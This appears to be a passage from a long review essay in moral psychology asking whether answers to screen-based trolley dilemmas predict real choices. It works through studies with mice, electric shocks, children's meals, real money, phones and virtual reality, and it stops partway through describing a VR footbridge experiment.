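# Do Moral Judgments Given on a Screen Predict What People Endorse in Person?

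## Judgment, choice and endorsement, and what it means for one to predict another

Most research on moral judgment uses written stories. A participant reads about a situation in which someone will come to harm, then types or clicks an answer, usually alone and without real consequences. Companies that train AI systems collect moral opinions in much the same way. It is an empirical question whether these answers predict what the same people would do, or would endorse, with the affected person in the room, but an awkward one because "moral answer" and "predict" can each mean several things.

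Suppose a woman answers "yes" when a questionnaire asks whether she would harm one person to spare two. Two weeks later, in a laboratory, she finds three people seated with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them are about to get a painful shock. She can redirect the shock to the third person by walking up to him, looking him in the eye and pressing a button on his shoulder, but she does nothing. Bostyn describes an experiment of this kind in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. His participants had first answered traditional written dilemmas, including one about a general deciding whether to bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten.

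Whether she has contradicted herself depends on whether her click reported a judgment, a choice or an endorsement. A *judgment* is a statement that an act is right, wrong, permissible or required. A *choice* is what a person does, or says they would do, when they must decide. *Endorsement* is a judgment or choice that the person still stands by after considering it. The woman's click reported an imagined choice. Nobody has asked her whether pressing the button would be right, or which of her two answers she stands by.

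Endorsing a choice is different from feeling at ease with it. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, separate a person's judgment and choice from what the philosopher Bernard Williams called moral residue, the bad feeling that lingers afterwards. A soldier who leaves injured civilians behind because helping them would endanger his unit may be sure that he chose rightly and still find it heart-wrenching. So guilt alone does not show that someone has withdrawn their endorsement. Feeling at ease does not prove endorsement either, since people sometimes revise a judgment to fit what they have already done.

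### Why an answer and an act may disagree

What people judge acceptable can differ from what they say they would do, even when both answers are given on paper. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 students pencil-and-paper dilemmas and asked two questions about each: "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" The students accepted the sacrifice of a few people for the good of more with a probability of 0.43 on the first question and 0.51 on the second, so some said they would do what they had called unacceptable. When the victim was a parent, child or sibling, the probability was higher on the first question (0.38) than on the second (0.30). *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* reports that adding background to a bare dilemma made people more willing to say they would act but did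 not change their judgments of acceptability.

A laboratory study that compares answers to "Is it acceptable?" on a screen with what people do in person changes the question as well as the setting, and changing the question alone can change people's answers.

If the researcher keeps the question the same and the woman's answer on screen still differs from her choice in the room, the cause may be weakness of will, which philosophers call akrasia. She may still think she ought to press the button but be unable to bring herself to do it. Tassy and colleagues connect their result to this idea and to Donald Davidson's proposal that the mind contains two partly independent systems, one that judges an action best and another that prompts a different one. Alternatively, she may have changed her view because, faced with three actual people, she noticed something the story left out. Some of Bostyn's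 participants reasoned that the pair at least had each other, while the third person would suffer alone.

The measurement may also be at fault. Perhaps she clicked carelessly, or did not believe the shocks were real. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford raise the possibility of such disbelief in an earlier experiment with mice. They add that its designers never asked participants for a moral judgment in either the imagined or the real case. They also mention the "hot-cold empathy gap", in which people in a calm state underestimate how much strong feeling will change their preferences. That would make the click a poor predictor even if it was careful and sincere.

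Colman and colleagues also suggest that what people consider permissible is only one of the things they weigh when they decide. If so, some apparent conflicts between judgment and choice aren't real. Someone can consistently think it permissible to press the button and still decline to press it. Judgment and choice conflict only when someone does what they judge wrong or fails to do what they judge required.

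Which answer to trust depends on which of these readings is right. If her will failed, the screen answer records what she endorses and the situation in person kept her from acting on it, but if she changed her mind for a good reason, the screen answer is out of date. To find out which happened, someone has to ask her what she thinks is right while she is in the situation, and again after she has had time to think.

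### What changes between the screen and the room

The *elicitation setting* of a moral answer is the conditions under which someone collects it: the medium, the stakes, who is present and who is watching. *Presence* means being in the same physical place as the people who are affected by a decision or witness it. A setting on a screen usually differs from one with presence in five ways.

- The harm is imaginary, so no answer costs anybody anything.
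- Text or pictures stand in for most of what a person on the spot would see and hear.
- The person affected is somewhere else, and may have no face or name.
- Nobody is watching.
- People answer alone, with no group to argue with or follow.

The woman in the laboratory faced several of these changes at once. The shock was real, the victim was within arm's reach and an experimenter was in the room, so we can't tell from her case which of them made the difference.

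### The switch and the footbridge

Two invented cases dominate the research. In the *switch dilemma*, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch to send it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the *footbridge dilemma*, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet people approve of pulling the switch more often than pushing the person. Cases like these, where harming one person would prevent harm to several, are called *sacrificial dilemmas*.

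Researchers call accepting the sacrifice the *utilitarian answer*, after the view that the best act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. Refusing it is the *deontological answer*, after the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they bring. We can't reliably infer people's reasoning from these labels. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, give the example of a participant who would pull the switch whether it saved five lives or only one. That person gives the utilitarian answer without regard to the number of lives saved. One of Bostyn's participants wanted to leave the matter to fate and avoid responsibility for choosing the victim, which is different from holding a principle against harming people. The dilemmas themselves are also part of the problem. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions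 and Tenuous Evidence*, report that five professional philosophers reviewed one widely used set and found that fewer than half of the dilemmas posed a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

### Averages and individuals

"Do screen answers predict answers in person?" combines two questions. One is whether the share of people who say yes differs between the settings, which is a *mean shift*. The other is whether knowing one person's screen answer helps to guess that person's answer in person, which is *individual prediction*. The share can stay the same even when screen answers don't help to predict individual answers, and vice versa.

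Here are 100 imaginary people who answer the same question in both settings.

| | Yes in person | No in person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on screen | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| No on screen | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 100 people, 60 say yes on the screen and 60 say yes in person, so the averages match exactly. But 36 of the 60 who said yes on the screen say yes in person, and so do 24 of the 40 who said no, which is 60% of each group. Knowing a person's screen answer therefore doesn't help predict their in-person answer, and 48 people changed their answers without moving the average.

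Now another 100 people.

| | Yes in person | No in person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on screen | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| No on screen | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

This time a person's screen answer is a good guide to their answer in person, even though the average drops from 80 to 60. Everyone who said no on the screen says no again in person, and three-quarters of those who said yes say yes again. Someone who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the screen answers were misleading.

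The usual summary is the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no answers. It equals the product of the two cells where the answers agree minus the product of the two cells where they disagree, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. The first table gives (36 × 16 − 24 × 24) / 2,400, which is 0. The second gives (60 × 20 − 20 × 0) / 1,960, or about 0.61. This is the highest phi possible with these totals, because when 80 people say yes in one setting and 60 in the other, at least 20 must change their answer. A shift in the average therefore limits how high the correlation can be.

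The first table is enough for someone estimating how a population would vote on a policy, but not for someone who wants to know how a particular nurse, juror or AI rater would act. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, the mouse experiment that Colman and colleagues criticised, reported on both the population question and the individual one. On the individual question, a correlation that is statistically significant among people facing an imagined dilemma but not among people facing a real one does not show that the two correlations differ. The analysis has to compare them directly, as Evans (2019) pointed out when reanalysing that experiment. Some of the disagreement between settings is also response instability, the tendency of people to change their answers when asked the same question again in the same setting.

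### One percentage, several moral meanings

Even a well-measured mean shift is weak evidence of what changed in people's moral thinking. If more people accept sacrificing one person to save five in one setting than in another, they may care more about the five lives, care less about the rule against killing, or be more willing to act regardless of the situation. All three would produce the same answer in a standard sacrificial dilemma.

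*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017) introduced the *CNI model*, which tries to separate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I). It uses four versions of each dilemma. In two of them a norm forbids the act (do not kill), and in the other two a norm requires it (save a life). Within each pair, the benefits of acting are greater than the harms in one version and smaller in the other. The researcher estimates C, N and I as probabilities from the pattern of answers across all four versions. For I, 0.5 is the neutral point.

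The arithmetic runs like a series of gates. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. If it does not, then with probability N it follows the norm. If neither applies, the person refrains with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. In the familiar case, where a norm forbids an act whose benefits exceed its costs, there are two routes to acting: the consequences decide, or neither consequences nor norm decides and the person leans towards action. So

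p(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

With C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5, this comes to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.51. Raise C to 0.4 and it becomes 0.58. Put C back and lower N to 0.2, and it becomes 0.58 again. Lowering I to about 0.33 has the same effect. People who have grown more concerned for the five, people who have grown less concerned about killing, and people who are merely readier to act all look identical in a standard dilemma. The other three versions tell them apart:

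| Probability of acting | Starting values | C up to 0.4 | N down to 0.2 | I down to 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids, benefits exceed costs | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Norm forbids, costs exceed benefits | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Norm requires, benefits exceed costs | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Norm requires, costs exceed benefits | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Traditional research uses only the top row.

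Psychopathy shows how badly that can mislead. Many studies had found that people with more psychopathic traits give more utilitarian answers, although nobody thinks they care more about the general good. In one experiment that Gawronski and colleagues reanalysed, C was 0.27 among people low in psychopathy and 0.13 among people high in it, while N fell from 0.36 to zero and I from 0.59 to 0.53. With these estimates, the formula gives the high group a higher probability of a "utilitarian" answer on a standard dilemma, 0.54 against 0.46, even though that group is about half as sensitive to consequences.

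The reverse can also happen, where the average stays the same while its parts change. In the same research programme, asking "Would you do it?" instead of "Is it acceptable?" lowered N, which pushes people towards acting, and raised I, which pushes them away from it. In one of the two experiments on this wording, the estimates imply a probability of acting of 0.45 under either question, so a researcher with only the top row would have reported no difference.

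Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin objected that many participants do not see the norms that the model's dilemmas supposedly contain, and that the order of the gates is arbitrary. Gawronski and colleagues agreed that one of the six original dilemmas had failed to register the intended norm, and advised researchers to drop it. They also agreed that no data could show whether C or N should come first, though swapping them left statistical significance unchanged in 21 of 24 comparisons. Reliability is a more serious problem for predicting individuals. When they estimated each person's scores from two halves of the same test, the reliability coefficients were 0.65 for C, 0.67 for N and only 0.35 for I, so the model is much safer for comparing groups than for describing one person.

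### Two processes, or one with a moving threshold

Much of the interest in screens and presence comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene's *dual-process theory*, which holds that fast, emotional processes tend to produce deontological answers and slow, deliberate reasoning tends to produce utilitarian ones. If that is right, people may answer differently in person because a victim who is present provokes stronger emotions, while a screen makes it easier to deliberate. The utilitarian answer can then seem like the considered one.

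The evidence that reflection moves people towards utilitarian answers is mixed at best. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane grant that dual processes play some part in moral dilemmas, but they cite experiments in which reflection moved some people from a utilitarian leaning to a deontological answer and others the opposite way. In an experiment that asked for a quick first answer and then a considered one, about 74% of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times, and only about 11% changed from deontological to utilitarian. Quinlan and Cohen, who review that result, also point to an experiment with over 1,400 participants in which neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task changed how often people accepted the sacrifice. Reflection may even make people more sensitive to norms. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, a news account of research with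 the CNI model, reports that participants told to think about reasons were more sensitive to norms than those told to rely on intuition. So whether an answer is utilitarian or deontological does not show whether the person endorses it.

Quinlan and Cohen go further, arguing that a researcher who treats an answer as evidence of utilitarian or deontological reasoning must assume that people use only those two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always yields the same answer, and that people never make errors in applying them. A 50/50 split could come from two groups that reason differently, from one kind of reasoning with a high error rate, or from people answering at random. Quinlan and Cohen make a similar criticism of the CNI model, which counts every error as a failure to attend to consequences or norms. Gawronski and colleagues had already said that C, N and I describe patterns in answers,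 not mental processes. That is a fair defence of the model, but it does not justify interpreting a change in N as a change in conscience.

Their alternative is that a single decision process produces both answers, labeled Option A and Option B. The person compares how much they value each outcome, with some noise, and acts if the case for acting exceeds a threshold, or *response criterion*. A new setting may change only the threshold. On this view, answers to the footbridge and switch dilemmas differ because people require a stronger case before they push someone, and people could answer imagined and real dilemmas differently without changing the kind of moral reasoning they use.

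This reading can be tested, because a threshold that moves by the same amount for everyone leaves people in the same order. In the second table above, raising the threshold makes the 20 people with the weakest case for acting switch from yes to no, and nobody switches the other way. If a setting shifts the average and also changes people's order, it must do more than move a shared threshold, unless the answers are so noisy that the order would have changed anyway. In the CNI model, a general reluctance to act should show up mostly in I, the parameter that the model measures worst in individuals.

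A shifted threshold would not make the difference morally meaningless. Quinlan and Cohen treat such biases as a way of weighing the consequences of an error. A person who requires stronger grounds before hurting someone in the same room may be applying a standard that they would endorse on reflection.

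## Imagined dilemmas compared with real consequences

To test how real consequences affect people's answers to moral dilemmas, researchers have to arrange for someone to be hurt or lose something, or at least convince participants that this will happen. The few who have done this used painful shocks, missed meals and small sums of money. Real stakes usually changed people's answers, but not always in the same direction.

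### Money against another person's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, had people choose between keeping money and sparing someone else pain. Each participant in Cambridge, the "Decider", met a supposed second volunteer, the "Receiver", who was secretly working for the experimenters. The Decider sat in the Receiver's chair, felt one low-level shock, and then went to another room with a £20 note. In each of 20 rounds, the Decider could pay up to £1 to weaken the next shock to the Receiver. Paying the full pound cancelled the shock, and paying nothing meant the strongest one. After each payment, a video showed the Receiver's hand reacting. At the end, a random draw multiplied the leftover money by up to ten, so a Decider could take home up to £200. The video showed shocks the Receiver had taken earlier, and nobody was in pain during the task.

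The 20 people who did the task for real kept £12.52 of their £20 on average. Another 26 people read a short description and imagined the situation, and their average was £1.53. The researchers had also described the task to 88 other people and asked whether participants would do more or less harm when it was real, and 74% wrongly predicted less.

The two averages are about two standard deviations apart, a huge gap for a psychology experiment, but the two groups answered different questions. Deciders made 20 choices on a sliding scale and could pay 40p to let a weaker shock through. Those who imagined it had to say whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money. If two of the 26 said they would keep everything and the other 24 would give it all up, the average would be £1.54 and the standard deviation £5.43, both within a penny of the published figures. So probably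 nobody imagined keeping about £1.50. The same problem affects the paper's finding that 7% of the imagining group would keep some of the money, whereas every Decider did. A Decider who held back a few pence in just one of the 20 rounds would count as keeping some.

The difference in format can't explain all of the gap, because nearly everyone who imagined the task said they would spend the full £20 to protect the Receiver, and none of the Deciders spent that much. But it does make the comparison of £12.52 with £1.53 a poor measure of how much real stakes matter. FeldmanHall and colleagues also note that they recruited the Deciders for a study of "economic decisions", while the other group imagined taking part in a psychology experiment. They think the gap is too large for this to explain.

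In their second study, which is more informative, they kept the stakes imaginary but made the task more lifelike in steps. In one version, 63 people read a longer description. In another, 18 people worked through the 20 rounds on a computer. In the "near-real" version, 15 people met the Receiver, felt the sample shock and then played all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They saw a blue screen where the Deciders had seen the video. People kept more imaginary money at each step, and the near-real group kept about as much as the Deciders had kept of the real money (p = 0.91).

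FeldmanHall and colleagues attribute this to how much people have to imagine. When a story gives few details, the rule against hurting others is more vivid than the money. As details are added, the money starts to influence people's choices. If this explanation is right, people can predict fairly well what they would do, provided that someone first takes them through the procedure.

That may be right, but the groups are small. If answers in the near-real group varied as much as the Deciders' did, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of £3. Each step also changed more than one thing. The computer version replaced a written story with 20 separate decisions. The near-real version added a meeting with the Receiver and a sample shock, which participants in the real task rated at only 3.25 out of 10 for pain. People kept more money after meeting the person they were supposed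 to be hurting. This is surprising if presence makes people kinder, but the sample shock may have taught them that the shocks were milder than they had feared.

Even the real version involved little in-person contact. The Deciders had met the Receiver, but they made their choices in a different room and saw the results on a screen. No one asked them whether keeping the money was right. They rated themselves as more responsible for the pain than either the experimenter or the Receiver, but people can accept responsibility for a choice without endorsing it.

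### Five mice or one

The Cambridge task set self-interest against harm, so it had no utilitarian or deontological answer in the usual sense. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) wanted a real sacrificial dilemma, and in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* they used mice as the victims. They reasoned that human victims would have to consent, and that a victim who has agreed to be hurt is no longer the innocent bystander of the trolley problem.

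In an online questionnaire, 208 students read ten dilemmas and rated on a five-point scale how appropriate the utilitarian option was in each, then rated the deontological option separately. One to two weeks later they came to the laboratory one at a time. Each found a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The experimenter then started the timer and stayed in the background. In all, 192 students completed the session, and one left on seeing the cages. The shocks were not real, so nothing happened when the timer ran out. A separate group of 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

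On paper, 34% of students refused to sacrifice the single mouse, compared with 16% in person. Different students answered in each condition, so these figures show only a difference between group averages.

To test whether approval of utilitarian options predicted each student's choice, the researchers used the ten written dilemmas that everyone had rated beforehand. They calculated an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of pressing the button change with each extra point of approval. An odds ratio of 1 means no link. The ratio was 2.14 among the students who only imagined the mice and 1.35 among those who faced them, which was too close to 1 to rule out chance.

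The written answers did predict how the students experienced the choice. Those who had approved of sacrifices on paper pressed the button sooner, doubted themselves less and felt less uncomfortable. But empathy, psychopathic traits and enjoyment of hard thinking did not predict who would press it, although all three had correlated with the answers to the written dilemmas.

According to dual-process theory, live animals in a cage should have produced more refusals than a paragraph about them, but the share of refusals halved. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets speculate that people with no experience of such situations misjudge their own inclinations, or that answers on paper serve more to signal virtue.

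A third possibility is that many students didn't believe in the shocks. Asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they answered 55% on average. Colman and colleagues doubted that discomfort proved belief, and asked who had been deceived, "the participants or the experimenters?" Bostyn and Roets replied in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019) that they had also measured scepticism directly. Only 12 students had been completely certain of a bluff, and excluding them didn't change the results. This addresses the worry that a few sceptics distorted the results, but a typical student may still have been only about half convinced, and so faced a weaker dilemma than the one on paper.

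### Was there really no link?

Bostyn and Roets did not find a link between the written answers and the real choices, but one may still exist. By their calculation, their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74. They could easily have missed a weaker link, including one as large as the 1.35 they observed.

Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt compared the two odds ratios, 1.35 and 2.14, and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets agreed that the comparison was needed but replied that, with only 83 students in the imagined group, the test had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Each side then calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. Evans and Brandt's was 3.47 in favour of no difference. Bostyn and Roets's was 5.11 in favour of a stronger link in the imagined dilemma than in the real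 one, but they conceded that neither number was large enough to be conclusive.

Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, reanalysed the real choices alone. The students had rated both options in every written dilemma, so Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to measure which option each student preferred and by how much. The odds ratio rose to 1.56, with a p-value of 0.077. The original analysis had produced a Bayes factor of 5.61 in favour of no link, but the new score produced one of 0.95, which favours neither side.

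Bostyn and Roets objected that dual-process theory treats the two inclinations as independent, so subtracting one from the other makes little sense. They added that a difference score gives the same value to a student who finds both options acceptable and a student who finds neither acceptable. This is a fair complaint about describing people's moral outlooks, but it matters less for predicting a choice between two options, which presumably depends on which one the person prefers. Still, a borderline p-value from a second analysis of the same data is weak evidence. The mouse data are about as compatible with a weak link as with none, and nobody in the exchange argued for a strong one.

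Colman and colleagues object that nobody was asked for a moral judgment about the mice, so the change in question, as well as the change in setting, may explain the result. But the students who only imagined the mice also went from rating what was "appropriate" to answering "Would you press the button?", and their written ratings still predicted their answers. If the link really was weaker for students in the room with the mice, the wording can't be the whole reason.

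Other critics thought prediction was the wrong test. In *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) point out that hardly anyone ever has to decide whom to sacrifice, whereas everyone judges other people's decisions. Answers to imagined dilemmas show what people think the rules of their community are and whom they would trust. Observers tend to think badly of someone who sacrifices one person to save several, although most of them would have done the same if the mouse result generalises.

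Plunkett and Greene defend the dilemmas on other grounds. They are interested in the contrast between cases such as the switch and the footbridge. They say that complaining that such dilemmas don't measure differences between people is like complaining that an optical illusion doesn't measure eyesight. Bostyn and Roets agree that the dilemmas are useful even if they don't predict behaviour, but they also defend studying differences between people. These arguments don't help anyone predict what a particular person will do from that person's answers on a screen.

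### Children's meals

Before the mouse experiment, Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford ran trolley problems with real stakes. The victims were children in a Ugandan orphanage, and the harm was a missed meal. Participants could click a switch so that one child, rather than five, lost a meal. Colman and colleagues compared these results with those of the mouse experiment.

| Share choosing the sacrifice | Imagined | Real |
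|---|---|---|
| Mice, students in Belgium | 66% | 84% |
| Children's meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Children's meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Real stakes made people more willing to sacrifice one for five in the mouse experiment but less willing in the meal experiment. The drop in the meal experiment was about twice as large among the Chinese participants as among the British.

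Bostyn and Roets answered that losing a meal is a different kind of harm. The meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children ended up with more food than they would otherwise have had, whatever participants chose. The loss also happened weeks later and on another continent. We can't tell whether presence explains the opposite results, because the experiments differed in several ways that could each have reversed the direction. The mice were in the room and the children were not, but the victims' species, the kind of harm and the participants also differed, and the students with the mice had 20 seconds to decide.

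Unlike the mouse experiment, a later experiment by the same group collected moral judgments about the real decision as well as the decision itself. Some participants could save five meals by clicking a switch. Others had to drag a photograph of a single child into the path of the threat, an on-screen version of the footbridge. People judged dragging the photograph less permissible than clicking the switch, as they do in imagined dilemmas, but their actual choices did not differ significantly between the two versions. This is a problem for Plunkett and Greene's defence, because the contrast they value most appeared in people's judgments but not clearly in their actions, although Colman and colleagues warn against treating a nonsignificant difference as proof that there was none. People's ratings of how right the act was were still related to whether they did it.

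The group also tested whether judgments themselves change when the stakes are real. This time the victims were people who had taken part in a quiz and stood to lose their winnings. Participants who saw this happen judged it differently from those who read about it. So when people choose differently in person than on a screen, they may have changed their judgment rather than acted against it.

### Electric shocks to people

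The largest experiment with victims in the room used people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) gave 794 participants, across two studies, the choice between letting two of the experimenters' helpers be shocked and having a third shocked instead. The shocks were real, unlike those in the mouse experiment. But the helpers had agreed to be there, a problem Bostyn had earlier used mice to avoid. Participants who think of the helpers as volunteers may find it easier to shock any of them, or may feel less need to intervene.

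Unlike the mouse researchers, the team found that answers to traditional written dilemmas predicted what people did. In the abstract they write that the answers "moderately predict real-life behavior", but Bostyn, in his essay for general readers, calls the connection "only very modest". Neither description comes with a coefficient. If half of all participants chose the sacrifice in each setting, a phi coefficient of 0.3, which psychologists conventionally call medium, would mean that 65% of people gave the same answer both times. A phi of 0.1, conventionally small, would mean 55%, compared with 50% for coin flips. Even with a medium correlation, someone using the written answers to forecast individual choices would often be wrong.

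The first study also varied physical proximity. Some participants had to act up close to shock the third person, while others could do it from a distance. In written dilemmas, differences like this are associated with large differences in approval, as between the footbridge and switch cases. Here, proximity had no significant effect on what people chose. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported the same result with 438 participants, so the proximity finding probably rests on about that many people, not all 794. Live people were at risk in both conditions, so the finding is about being near or farther away, not about presence compared with a screen. The second study varied whether the potential victims were men or women, and this made no significant difference either.

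After participants watched the shocks happen, the experimenters gave them the same choice again with the same three people, a step that written dilemmas almost never include. About a third switched, most of them because they wanted to spread the pain fairly. One said they had deliberately done the opposite of the first time. According to Bostyn, the researchers could not predict a person's second decision from the first.

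About two-thirds of participants made the same choice twice, but this much agreement can occur even when the first choice doesn't help predict the second. If a large majority prefers one option in both rounds, many people will repeat their choice by chance alone. Suppose 79% choose that option each time, and the two choices are unrelated. Then 62% (0.79 × 0.79) choose it twice and another 4% choose the other option twice, which adds up to about two-thirds.

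People who switched could still have had stable values. Someone who believes in sharing burdens should switch, because after the first round only some of the volunteers have suffered. The dilemmas about the single mouse and the five on the tracks involve no earlier harm, so a person who cares about taking turns can't show it in a questionnaire about them. Participants' other reasons, such as the thought that the pair at least had each other's company, also depended on details of the situation in the room. Written dilemmas may fail to predict some real choices because they give people no chance to express such considerations.

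### Real money and an empty room

The mouse experiment and the one with human shocks both changed the stakes and the surroundings together. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) made the stakes real and kept everything else on a screen. He recruited 301 people online who had answered six ordinary trolley problems for him four to five years earlier. The tracks now held bags of money, each one a $1 bonus belonging to another participant. Doing nothing destroyed the bags on the main track, and pulling the lever destroyed the bags on the sidetrack. Participants went through 15 combinations, such as five bags against one or one against three. Dickinson then randomly picked a combination to count for real and one person in each group whose decision determined what the others were paid. The decision did not affect the decider's own bonus.

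The earlier answers still had some predictive value despite the delay. Dickinson classed people as utilitarian if they always chose the option that destroyed less. People who were utilitarian in the imagined cases were 13 percentage points more likely to be utilitarian with real money, after he adjusted for age, sex and several other characteristics. The difference fell to 7 points when he counted only the combinations with bags on both tracks, where saving some people's money means destroying someone else's. That result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058), even on his lenient, preregistered one-sided test.

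The smaller figure is the relevant one for sacrificial dilemmas, and even that may be too high. Only about 5% of participants ever left the lever alone when pulling it would have saved more bags than it destroyed, yet about 13% failed to be consistently utilitarian in the combinations with bags on both tracks. Most of the failures must therefore have come from people who pulled the lever and destroyed more money than they had to, which a deontologist would not recommend either. They may have been careless, confused or spiteful. A test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, was a more robust predictor than any personality trait. Each extra point on its 0-to-6 scale was associated with a rise of 3 percentage points in the chance of being classed as utilitarian, so a four-point gap on the test predicted about as large a difference as the whole record of earlier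 trolley answers.

There are other reasons for caution. A dollar is a small loss, and the pictures mistakenly labelled each bag as $5, though the instructions said $1 throughout. About 80% of the participants came from the two ends of a scale running from "dark" personality traits such as sadism to "light" ones such as faith in humanity, so the sample was not typical.

Still, the design shows that imagined answers can predict real choices to some extent when nobody is watching and no victim is in sight. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues also found a link in the experiment with human shocks, with the victims present. This rules out a simple pattern in which the link holds on a screen but disappears in person, which would have isolated the effect of presence. Dickinson describes the results of the mouse research as mixed, and the team in Ghent published a replication in 2025.

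### How far one answer predicts another

No single correction would convert average screen answers into average real ones across these experiments. Real stakes made people in Cambridge look more selfish than people who only imagined the task. They made Belgian students more willing to sacrifice a mouse, but British and Chinese participants less willing to take away a child's meal. Adding the 18 points from the mouse experiment to the imagined answers about meals would therefore move those estimates in the wrong direction. People's own expectations seem to be no better a guide, since 74% got the direction wrong in Cambridge.

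For individuals, the evidence suggests a weak positive link. A weak link is less useful for prediction when most people make the same choice. In the mouse experiment, 84% of the students pressed the button, so predicting "press" for every student would have been right 84% of the time. Improving on that would require using the written answers to identify the students who refused. But if we take the odds ratio of 1.35 at face value, even a student who had called every sacrifice in the questionnaire "absolutely inappropriate" would have had about a 74% chance of pressing, so "press" would still have been the best guess for every student.

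The questionnaire was probably not the cause of the poor prediction, since its ten items were consistent with one another, with a reliability coefficient of 0.86. The problem may be the other measurement, a single button press by a nervous student with 20 seconds to think. One act is a noisy sign of a person's general disposition, so even a perfect questionnaire would predict it imperfectly. Estimating how imperfectly would require measuring how much a person's choice varies when the same decision is repeated, which none of these experiments does. The second round of human shocks comes closest, but by then the participants had watched somebody get hurt.

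The second round also gives a standard for judging the screen answers. A choice made in the room didn't predict the same people's next choice a few minutes later, so it is fairly impressive that a questionnaire from two weeks earlier predicted anything. Some of the apparent failure of imagined dilemmas reflects how hard it is to predict any single moral choice from another.

The near-real task in Cambridge suggests one way to better predict real choices. When people met the other volunteer, felt the sample shock and went through every round, their imagined choices were about the same on average as the real ones. But nobody did both versions, so the experiment could not test whether an imagined task like this also predicts which people will keep the money.

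## Phones, computers and virtual reality

In the Cambridge experiment, people who only imagined the task chose to keep more money as the researchers made it more lifelike, although nobody's pain depended on the answer. So the way a moral problem is presented can affect even hypothetical choices. Some researchers have tested this by showing people dilemmas on a phone or a computer. Others have replaced written dilemmas with virtual reality (VR), which surrounds the participant with a computer-generated scene.

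### Phone or computer

In *Contemporary morality*, Barque-Duran, Pothos and colleagues (2017) gave 1,010 people dilemmas on a smartphone or a PC. On the phone, 33.5% accepted pushing the man off the footbridge, compared with 22.3% on the computer. The gap was smaller for the switch dilemma. They concluded that the device matters in "high-conflict" dilemmas like the footbridge, where saving more people conflicts with a strong aversion to the act.

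An eleven-point difference is enough to mislead someone who compares surveys. With these figures, if 20% of respondents answered one survey on a phone and 80% did so in a repeat a few years later, approval of pushing would rise from about 25% to 31% without anyone changing their mind.

The direction of the effect was surprising because people supposedly use phones in a hurry, and according to dual-process theory a hurried person should rely on gut feeling and refuse the sacrifice. Barque-Duran and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 250 and 300 people, in which they limited the time for answering and varied the instructions about time. They took the combined results as evidence that phones make utilitarian answers more likely even though phones are associated with haste. This may be less surprising than it seems, since the experiment with over 1,400 participants that Quinlan and Cohen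 cite found no effect of time pressure.

The researchers' explanation is psychological distance, the sense that an event is remote from oneself. People tend to think about remote events abstractly, which may give saving five people more weight than the physical act of shoving a man. In a fourth experiment, with 1,211 people, the researchers measured psychological distance and found what they call "some first evidence" for this idea. Their caution is warranted because even if people who feel more distant also give more utilitarian answers, something else may have caused both. The abstract of an earlier conference version, *The impact of the Digital Age in Moral Judgments*, covers the first three experiments and mentions neither high-conflict dilemmas nor psychological distance. The researchers may have arrived at both ideas after seeing their first results. If so, those results can't also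 count as a test of them.

### Standing on the footbridge

VR differs from phones and computers in much more than screen size. For *Virtual Morality* (2016), Francis, Howard and colleagues built what they believe was the first immersive version of the footbridge dilemma. The participant wore a headset and headphones and held a joystick. She first practised by pushing a virtual object when she heard a tone. Then she was on a footbridge with a large man in front of her. Nothing happened for 30 seconds. A voice then told her to look behind her because a train was coming, and she could turn and see it heading for five people on the track. After another 25 seconds, someone who was supposedly too far away to help called out that she could save the people by pushing the large person onto the track, and that it was her choice. She had ten seconds to push with the joystick or do nothing. The people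 on the track began to shout, and the man shouted too if she pushed him. She stayed in the scene for five more seconds to see who died.

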